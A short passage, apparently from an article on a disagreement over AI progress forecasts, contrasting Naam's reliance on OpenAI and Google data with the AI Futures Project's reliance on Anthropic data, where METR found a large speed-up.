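Naam did not change his view either, and his reasons show where the disagreement could be settled. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because he says Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on data from Anthropic, where METR found the large speed-up. Both sides may be right about the companies they looked at.
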